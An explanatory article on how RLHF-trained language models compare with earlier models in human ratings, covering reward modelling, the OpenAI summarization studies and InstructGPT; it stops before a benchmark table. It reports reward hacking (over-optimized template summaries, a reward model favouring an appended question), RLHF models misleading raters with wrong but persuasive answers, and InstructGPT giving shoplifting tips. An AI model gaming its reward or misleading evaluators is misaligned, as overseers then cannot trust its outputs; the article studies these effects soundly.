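# Findings of published human comparisons of language models before and after RLHF

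## What is compared, and what raters' approval can show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers have used it or a similar method to train most chat assistants since.

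Since 2019, researchers have studied the effects of RLHF by asking people to choose between or grade outputs from models before and after the training, usually without telling them which model produced which output. The results depend on which earlier model the researchers chose, what they asked raters to judge, and how much time the raters had. A favorable rating shows that an answer pleased or convinced the rater. Determining whether the answer was correct requires a separate measurement, which many comparisons do not include.

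### From base model to RLHF

The starting point is a base model, which developers train only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a question, such a model may answer it or continue the text in some other way. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and an executive order on faith-based organizations, and a definition of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

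Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. People write or select good answers to sample requests, and developers continue training the base model on those examples, still by next-token prediction. The best-known use of the whole sequence is InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from OpenAI's GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

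After SFT, labelers compare answers. For a prompt $x$ they see two or more outputs and state which they prefer, which gives pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the difference between two scores to the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

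$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the average of the corresponding loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the two answers score the same, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the prediction is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so a score has no meaning by itself. The pairs also don't record why a labeler chose an answer, so a vote for a wrong but persuasive answer affects the loss in the same way as a vote for a correct one.

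In the last step developers let the model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and change the model's parameters to raise the expected score. They do not raise it without restraint. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

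where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of its starting point. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from the old one. For a single sampled answer the penalty comes to $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$: an answer ten times as probable as before costs about 2.3 times $\beta$ in reward. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to where it began.

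The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training pairs. Far from that text, an optimizer can find bad outputs that score high. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that the penalty grows without limit if the model gives any probability to text that had zero probability under the starting model. It offers much less protection against fluent, plausible wrong answers, since the starting model already produces many of them.

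The classic RLHF recipe trains the model with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes four models running together: the one in training, the frozen copy, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect from a given point in the text. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer does better than the estimate and less probable if it does worse, and it limits the size of each step.

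With unlimited optimization, the objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues restate: an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, then with $\beta$ at 0.5 the higher-reward answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other. In this idealized form, RLHF reweights answers that the starting model could already give, using a score that stands in for people's preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same equation to fit the language model to the preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

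### Which model stands for "before"

"Before RLHF" can refer to the base model, the base model with a prompt that contains instructions or a few worked examples, the SFT model, or an earlier release that had itself been through RLHF. Only a comparison with the SFT model from the same run isolates the effect of the last stage. A gain over the base model includes whatever SFT contributed, part of which may simply be answering the question and then stopping. In the InstructGPT work, raters' preferences rose at every step from base to prompted base to SFT to PPO, so attributing the whole difference between the base and PPO models to RLHF also credits it with the gains from prompting and SFT.

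Some developers do preference training without an SFT stage, as Bai, Jones and colleagues did at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They compared their models with a "context-distilled" model, one trained to behave as though a fixed prompt preceded every conversation. They regard context distillation as much closer to prompting than to fine-tuning.

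The term "reference model" can also cause confusion. Training papers use it for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes may be the SFT model or the pretrained base. In a human comparison, the reference model is whichever model produced the alternative outputs that raters saw, and it may not be the same model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The effect of RLHF is harder to isolate in newer models. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, a longer process that now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and often runs through many rounds. When a company compares this year's assistant with last year's, the differences may therefore come from changes other than RLHF.

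### What the measures measure

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that people commonly call "quality". The first is what developers want, for instance correct answers, as judged by careful evaluators with no time limit. The second is the verdict of an individual rater, who may be hurried. The third is the score from a reward model, which imitates the rater's verdict. RLHF directly optimizes the reward model's score, but human comparisons usually report raters' verdicts.

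The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output to the other's. A win rate of 50% means parity, and ties are often counted as half a win for each model. Raters can prefer one answer when both are wrong or both are correct, so a win rate does not measure either model's accuracy.

Elo-style scores, named after the chess rating system, place many models on one scale. If model A scores $d$ points above model B, raters should prefer A in a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their comparisons, which is 64% for a gap of 100 points and 76% for 200. Suppose an SFT model scores 150 points above its base model, and the RLHF model scores another 50 above that. Raters would then prefer the RLHF model to the base model in 76% of comparisons but to the SFT model in only 57%, and either figure could be reported as the effect of RLHF. Only the differences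 between scores are meaningful, so scores from two pools of models can't be compared unless the pools share a model.

For tasks with a known right answer, researchers can ask raters whether a single output is correct and check the verdicts. This yields four figures:

- **Correctness**, or accuracy: the share of outputs that are in fact right.
- **Approval rate**: the share that raters judge right, whether or not they are.
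- **False-positive rate**: among wrong outputs, the share that raters judge right.
- **Evaluation error rate**: the share of all outputs on which the rater's verdict is mistaken in either direction.

Raters' approval can rise without any gain in correctness, as an invented example shows. Two models answer the same 100 questions, and both get the same 50 right. Raters approve 45 of each model's correct answers. They also approve 20 of the earlier model's wrong answers and 32 of the later model's.

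| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers approved | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 32 |
| Approval rate | 65% | 77% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 64% |
| Evaluation error rate | 25% | 37% |

Raters' approval rises by twelve points while accuracy stays the same, so the whole increase comes from wrong answers that raters approved. Someone who relied on their approval would be wrong more often with the later model, because only 58% of its approved answers are right, compared with 69% for the earlier model.

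The same 77% could have come about honestly. If raters had kept their old habits, approving 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a real improvement in accuracy from 50% to 74% would have produced exactly that approval rate. Approval is a mixture:

$$\text{approval} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{share of right answers approved} + (1-\text{accuracy}) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

A study that reports only the left-hand side cannot say which term on the right has grown.

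Wen and colleagues compute the false-positive rate only on questions that both of their models got wrong, because errors on some questions are easier to spot than on others. Otherwise, if the later model had learned to solve the questions whose wrong answers are easy to catch, its remaining errors would be the hard-to-catch ones, and its false-positive rate would rise even though it had become no more misleading on any given question.

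### What blinding removes

In a blinded comparison, raters are not told which model produced an output. This prevents them from favoring a company they like or marking an answer down because it comes from the old version, but they can still sometimes identify the model from the text.

A base model's answers are the easiest to recognize without a label. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same Nvidia base model. It reports that the base model did not end its answers, because the token that marks the end of a turn had never been trained. A rater who sees one answer finish and another run on can guess which came from the base model. A stock refusal or a habitual layout of headings and bullet points can also reveal the source, especially to raters who judge hundreds of outputs from the same two models. A comparison is partially blinded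 when style or setting can still reveal the source, and comparisons with an unprompted base model are often only partially blinded.

Style can also sway raters who don't know where an answer came from. Huang and colleagues let visitors question pairs of anonymous models and showed the models' names only after the vote. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes overall, 57% when the two answers were close in length, and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Lists and bold type were also associated with more votes.

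The effect of length varies with the task. In *SocialArena* (2026), a role-play test, the longer output won only 51% of comparisons. The outputs were short, and annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify each choice. They still chose the second output somewhat more often than the first, 43.6% against 39.2%. Varying the order of the outputs helps counter this bias, which hiding the models' names doesn't affect.

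One remedy is to correct for style statistically. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models, publishes a version of its ranking with "style control", which, as *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) explains, tries to separate substance from answer length and formatting. The method adds differences in length, headings, lists and bold type to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimates how much of each vote they account for. When *VisionArena* (2024) applied it to votes on models that answer questions about images, some models with unusually long outputs fell sharply in the ranking. In the votes that Huang and colleagues collected, Nvidia's own assistant led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161 before the correction, and the two were level after it.

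The correction uses only a token count, so it treats a padded answer the same as one that is long because it covers what the person asked. One model in the same study came last in a first round of votes, when its median answer was 61 tokens long. After further training on those votes, its median answer was 508 tokens long, and its style-controlled gap to Nvidia's assistant had shrunk from 207 points to 35. The longer answers probably contained more of what people wanted, but the gap could also have shrunk because the correction removed too little of the effect of length.

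## Summaries and story continuations, 2019 and 2020

Two OpenAI studies, in which paid contractors judged short texts, established the procedure that most later comparisons follow. The models were small by today's standards, and each did one narrow task. OpenAI later applied the method to general instructions with InstructGPT. The labelers in the 2019 study rewarded something the researchers hadn't wanted, and those in the 2020 study showed through their votes that a reward model had gone wrong.

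### Story continuations and copied summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 separately on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Labelers from the company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

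Labelers preferred story continuations from the model trained on 5,000 human choices to those from the untuned model on 88% of 1,024 test passages for happy tone and 86% for description, by majority vote of three people. Models trained on 20,000 choices did about as well. The researchers also trained a model against an automatic sentiment classifier that they had fitted to Amazon reviews, and labelers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases. These figures cover only tone and description, because the labelers' instructions did not mention coherence. The researchers relied on the KL penalty to preserve it.

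Summaries took 60,000 choices, which the researchers collected while training ran, so that labelers kept seeing the current model's output. The resulting model won these shares of its comparisons:

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| SFT on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| SFT followed by RLHF | 80% | 74% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
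| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues found that the small model had mostly learned to copy from the source, which would explain why it beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the source's first three sentences. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the share of sentences that did not appear in the source; the rest were copied. The researchers also read summaries of 30 texts from each collection and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

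| Model | Sentences copied whole (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 |
| SFT | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 |
| SFT followed by RLHF | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |
| RLHF without SFT | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |

The models copied partly because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to mark down information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. Untuned GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, and the copied sentence was usually true, whereas the models that paraphrased often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. Labelers chose the copies, the reward model learned to score them highly, and PPO made them more frequent. The tuned model began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". Untuned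 GPT-2 also skipped the greetings, so the labelers' choices may not explain this.

The researchers considered the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, although they published no count. They concluded that these summaries lost so heavily because labelers, who wanted to work quickly, had settled on a shortcut, which OpenAI phrased as "if the summary copies, then select it." Recognizing a copied sentence takes less time than checking a paraphrase against the source. Fast turnaround also made quality control harder, and the researchers did not catch the habit in time.

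The agreement figures are consistent with this account. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler 38%. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. These figures come from the paper's agreement table, but its main text gives 46% for a researcher and a labeler, so they may agree as often as two labelers do.

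The win rates couldn't reveal the problem because the evaluators came from the same pool of labelers who had supplied the training data, and they would prefer a model that had learned their shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" for that reason and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

The 97% win over SFT also doesn't isolate the effect of adding RLHF to SFT, because the winning model was trained without SFT. The model trained with both wrote accurate summaries for 11 of 30 Reddit posts and 20 of 30 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for SFT alone. With samples this small, those differences could easily be due to chance. The study's table of human comparisons doesn't compare those two models directly.

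### Trained labelers and longer summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the labeling. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Labelers were trained, received regular feedback and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The researchers collected labels in large batches between model training runs, which left time to check them. Labelers came to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

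The models resembled GPT-3 and had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. Each was trained with SFT on Reddit posts and the posters' own TL;DRs, then with PPO against a reward model of the same size. The final dataset contained about 65,000 human comparisons. In the main test, labelers chose between a model's summary and the poster's own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model.

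Here SFT was the stage before RLHF, so the comparison between models of equal size isolates what RLHF added. It does not show that labelers' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them, because the supervised models imitated summaries by Reddit users, while the RLHF models also drew on thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labelers write an equivalent set of good summaries for the supervised models. Labelers gave only 23% of the human-written summaries the top mark for overall quality, so those summaries also set a modest standard.

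In a second test, labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Coverage was how much of the post's important information the summary included, accuracy was whether the post supported the summary's statements, and coherence was how easy the summary was to read on its own. The RLHF models beat the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size. Accuracy is relatively easy to judge in this task because labelers have the whole source. A gain in accuracy here doesn't show that RLHF would improve accuracy on questions that require outside knowledge, and OpenAI acknowledged that the models still produced inaccurate summaries.

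The large gain in coverage raises the question of length, since a longer summary has room for more of the post. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RLHF models drifted toward the limit of 48 tokens. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices, using the identity of the two models and the ratio of the summaries' lengths:

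$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \gamma \log(\ell_A/\ell_B)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the strength of a model, $\ell$ the length of a summary, and $\gamma$ the effect of length. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero and the expected preference depends only on $q$. Correcting for length in this way lowered the larger RLHF model's win rate against human-written summaries from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. As with Chatbot Arena's style control, the correction may also remove some real differences in quality.

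The reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other people then compared the edited and original versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training against that reward model therefore pushed summaries to be longer than labelers' judgments justified.

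The new labelers' judgments also cast some doubt on part of the 2019 diagnosis. They too preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and this time the researchers checked the judgments and mostly agreed with them. In 20 cases they examined closely, where the opening sentences had won by a wide margin, the human-written summary left out a key point in 13 and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10. The news sites had written these summaries as highlights, often for readers who had already seen the headline. The 2019 labelers may therefore have had good reasons for some of their choices on news. On Reddit, however, copying did poorly with the new labelers, whereas the 2019 group had preferred the first three sentences to the author's own summary for 97% of posts. The 2020 study used a more carefully filtered set of posts, so better labeling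 may not explain the whole reversal.

### Training harder against one reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize a model before the reward model's scores stopped being useful. They kept an earlier version of their reward model fixed and used PPO to train a series of models from a supervised model, weakening the KL penalty to optimize harder. Labelers compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones, which gave an actual win rate for each model. The reward model's scores gave a predicted win rate for the same summaries.

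Light optimization against the reward model produced summaries that labelers preferred more often. With further training, the predicted win rate kept rising, but the actual win rate lagged behind and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. OpenAI reported that the best summaries had a predicted reward near the 99th percentile for human-written summaries.

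The most heavily trained model reached a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 for the study's final 6.7-billion-parameter model. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics began: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of unrelated posts followed the same template, including the question marks and a closing "pls" or "pls halp", but still conveyed the rough gist. One of the study's smaller reward models had a weakness that may be related. It usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice.

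All the models in this series were trained with RLHF, using the same reward model and the same kind of starting point. A comparison with the supervised model could show a clear gain, no difference or a loss, depending on which RLHF model a researcher picked. A published win rate applies to one strength of training, usually one the developers chose because its outputs looked good. It is a poor guide to what the same labels would have produced with a weaker penalty or a longer run. The reward score doesn't show where to stop either, because it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

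More human ratings can detect the 2020 failure, because labelers disliked the over-optimized summaries. They would not have detected the 2019 failure, because labelers kept approving of the copied sentences. In the terms that Wen and colleagues later used, the 2020 curve shows that the reward model stopped matching the raters' judgments, while in 2019 those judgments themselves differed from what the developers wanted.

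### What later work confirmed

Later human ratings also favored RLHF over SFT. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), evaluators preferred an RLHF model's summaries to those of its SFT baseline 73% of the time, and to the human-written Reddit summaries 80% of the time. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 training procedure with openly available Pythia models and again found that quality rose with model size. Their versions with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

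Most evidence on the over-optimization curve comes from experiments without human raters. Measuring it precisely takes a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the labelers. It judged pairs of outputs, smaller reward models learned from those judgments, and the researchers optimized language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose and then fell, as labelers' preference had in 2020. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

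$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20, and by 148 the model is no better than when it started. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. In these experiments a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early: the gold score depended on how far the model had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this last result might depend on their training settings.

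*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern outside PPO, in DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. The same formula fitted the win rates well. GPT-4 judged the outputs. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization brings no additional gain and risks a loss. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise the maximum gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted their experiments,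 which used up to 300,000 comparisons, though the labels again came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human labelers.

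## InstructGPT: a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred to GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT by applying the procedure from the summarization studies to the varied requests that OpenAI's customers sent to its models, including requests for stories, advertisements, lists of ideas and answers to questions. Labelers preferred the resulting models to GPT-3 by a wide margin. The paper's best-known claim is that labelers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The published evidence for that claim is indirect, and the small model scored far below GPT-3 on standard tests of reading and translation.

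### Labelers, prompts and models

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI to write the example answers for SFT, rank the outputs that trained the reward model, and carry out the main evaluations. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, and how well they answered delicate requests. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement, so they partly selected labelers who shared their judgments. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

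As in the 2019 study, the people who evaluated the models had also supplied the training data, but OpenAI supervised them more closely. Evaluators who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. The researchers split the prompts by customer, so the 3,196 test prompts came from people whose requests had not been used in training. These customers were still using the same product for similar purposes. In the reward model's dataset, 46% of prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas.

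The study compared five types of model, each with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters:

- **GPT-3**, the base model.
- **Prompted GPT-3**, the same model with a "few-shot" prefix, a fixed text with worked examples that the researchers placed before every request.
- **SFT**, which is GPT-3 after training on the labelers' example answers.
- **PPO**, a model that had also been through reinforcement learning against the reward model.
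- **PPO-ptx**, which is PPO with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The name InstructGPT refers to this version.

A single 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers of all three InstructGPT sizes, so the smallest learned from a reward model several times its size.

For each test prompt, labelers rated several outputs from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about each one, and then ranked them all, with ties allowed. The researchers reported how often labelers preferred each model's output to that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose that baseline because it performed near the middle of the group.

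Ouyang and colleagues do not state whether labelers knew which model had written an output. They probably didn't, since the screenshots show neutral names such as "Output A" and the published excerpt of the instructions refers only to "several text outputs". But labelers could often have guessed from the text. One published prompt is a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The comparison with unprompted GPT-3 was therefore partially blinded at best. SFT outputs were presumably harder to recognize, since that model had also learned to answer requests.

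### The gains from prompting, SFT and PPO

The table shows how often labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other models of the same size. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| Prompted GPT-3 | 71 ± 4% |
| SFT | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

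On an Elo-style scale, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 300 points, and its 71% win rate over GPT-3 with a good prefix corresponds to about 155. By that measure, the prefix closed about half the gap without any training. Two members of Ouyang's team spent only an hour each trying prefixes, and the team kept the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. A longer search might have closed more of the gap.

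The 73.4% win rate against SFT is the paper's best estimate of what RLHF added, but it also reflects a difference in data. The SFT model learned from about 13,000 prompts, 89% of them written by labelers. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, 80% of them from customers, and PPO used another 31,000 customer prompts. The PPO models therefore benefited from more human judgments, on prompts more similar to those in the test. Some of their advantage might have disappeared if labelers had written example answers to the same customer prompts.

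PPO also started from a different model than the SFT baseline. OpenAI trained the baseline for 16 passes over the example answers, but trained PPO's starting model for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. This difference probably matters less, because OpenAI tried several starting points and PPO's results did not seem sensitive to the choice.

The comparison with FLAN and T0 models tests whether any training on instructions would have produced the same gain. FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with instructions attached. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and kept the version of each model that the reward model scored highest. Labelers rated both about level with prompted GPT-3 and below the SFT model, which had learned from far fewer examples. The researchers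 attributed this to a mismatch between the academic tasks and what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The FLAN and T0 models might have done much better on a test consisting mostly of classification tasks.

### The indirect comparison behind the 1.3-billion-parameter claim

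The InstructGPT paper's abstract states that people preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), repeats the claim. The supporting graph compares each model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which the small InstructGPT beat more often than the large GPT-3 did. The paper reports head-to-head win rates over GPT-3 only for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

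Labelers ranked several outputs at once, so some may have seen outputs from the small InstructGPT and the large GPT-3 side by side. But Ouyang and colleagues did not publish a win rate for that pair or release the data needed to calculate one.

A model can do better against a shared opponent and still lose head to head. Suppose labelers rank three models on 100 prompts as follows:

| Number of prompts | Best | Second | Worst |
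|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Small model | Baseline | Large model |
| 25 | Large model | Baseline | Small model |
| 35 | Baseline | Large model | Small model |

The small model beats the baseline on 40 prompts, and the large model beats the baseline on only 25. However, the large model beats the small model on 60 prompts.

The Bradley–Terry formula excludes such reversals by assuming that each model has a single strength. If $O(A,B)$ is the odds that labelers prefer model A to model B, and S is the shared baseline, then

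$$O(A,B) = \frac{O(A,S)}{O(B,S)}$$

For win rates of 40% and 25%, the formula predicts that the small model would win 67% of direct comparisons, but it wins 40% of them in the invented rankings.

The FLAN and T0 results provide a check on the formula because they include comparisons with both the SFT baseline and InstructGPT itself. The FLAN model beat the baseline 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. InstructGPT beat it 73.4% of the time, so the formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88%. It actually beat them 78% and 79% of the time. The formula predicted the right winner in both cases but overestimated InstructGPT's win rate by about nine percentage points.

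Labelers therefore probably did prefer the small model to GPT-3, but there is no published win rate for that comparison, and a margin inferred from the graph could be too large. The 1-to-7 ratings, which labelers gave to each output separately, offer some support, since the researchers report that they largely follow the same pattern as the preferences. A reversal like the one in the invented example would also require GPT-3 to do best against the small model on the prompts where both lose to the baseline, which seems unlikely given how often GPT-3 didn't attempt the task at all.

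### Prompts, labelers and the change of instructions

The customers who wrote the test prompts were using an earlier InstructGPT model, trained only on example answers. They had reason to write direct instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. These often set up a pattern for the model to continue, such as a heading for baby names followed by "Alfred", "Theo" and an empty third line. The results did not change significantly, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes. The style of the prompts therefore can't explain most of the preference for InstructGPT.

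This second test still used requests that OpenAI's customers had made in the Playground, not requests from their finished products. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. The results may not carry over to people who use language models for other purposes.

OpenAI also asked labelers to infer what each customer wanted and to skip prompts that were very unclear. Labelers marked the intention as unclear in 7.9% of test prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading of a prompt could differ from what its writer meant, and they have no ratings from the writers. Labelers also couldn't see where the customer would use the answer, so they might prefer a polished paragraph when the customer needed a line to paste into a form.

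Labelers who had read the same instructions agreed with each other 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one labeler judge each comparison. Averaging over many prompts still gives a fairly precise win rate, but it doesn't show whether people consistently disagreed about certain kinds of request. These labelers chose InstructGPT's output 85% of the time, but OpenAI's customers might have chosen it more or less often.

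OpenAI instructed labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks in the final evaluation. In the evaluation, they could still choose a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low.

This change of instructions probably worked against InstructGPT, because OpenAI had trained it to meet one standard and then graded it by another. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT offered tips, including ways to hide the goods. GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions. Under the evaluation rules, GPT-3's useless output should probably have won. The change is therefore a poor explanation for InstructGPT's lead, but it makes the win rate harder to interpret, because a vote doesn't show which criterion decided it.

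Labelers' answers to the yes-or-no questions suggest some of the reasons they preferred the PPO models. Compared with GPT-3, these models more often attempted the right task, obeyed explicit limits such as a number of paragraphs, and used language suitable for a customer assistant. They also made up facts less often in closed-domain tasks. Labelers may therefore have preferred the PPO models largely because these models attempted what the prompt asked, which GPT-3 frequently did not.

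OpenAI's researchers had asked labelers to reward outputs that expressed uncertainty, and they suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and it listed the cannonball's size, weight and density before mentioning that the pumpkin might break.

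In a separate test, labelers judged how the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, the SFT model and InstructGPT continued 1,729 sentence openings, some of them rude or violent. They rated each continuation for toxicity and plausibility, then ranked the continuations by preference. When the prompt asked for respectful language, they rated InstructGPT's outputs less toxic than GPT-3's, but without that request the two were similar. Labelers ranked the SFT model last even though its outputs were the least toxic, so their preferences were a poor guide to toxicity. The SFT model's continuations were also the least plausible, and the researchers thought it might be producing very short or broken text.

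### Losses on public benchmarks

The same training lowered scores on several public tests with known answers, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The scores below are for models that received no worked examples. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and a reference translation. Higher scores are better in every row.

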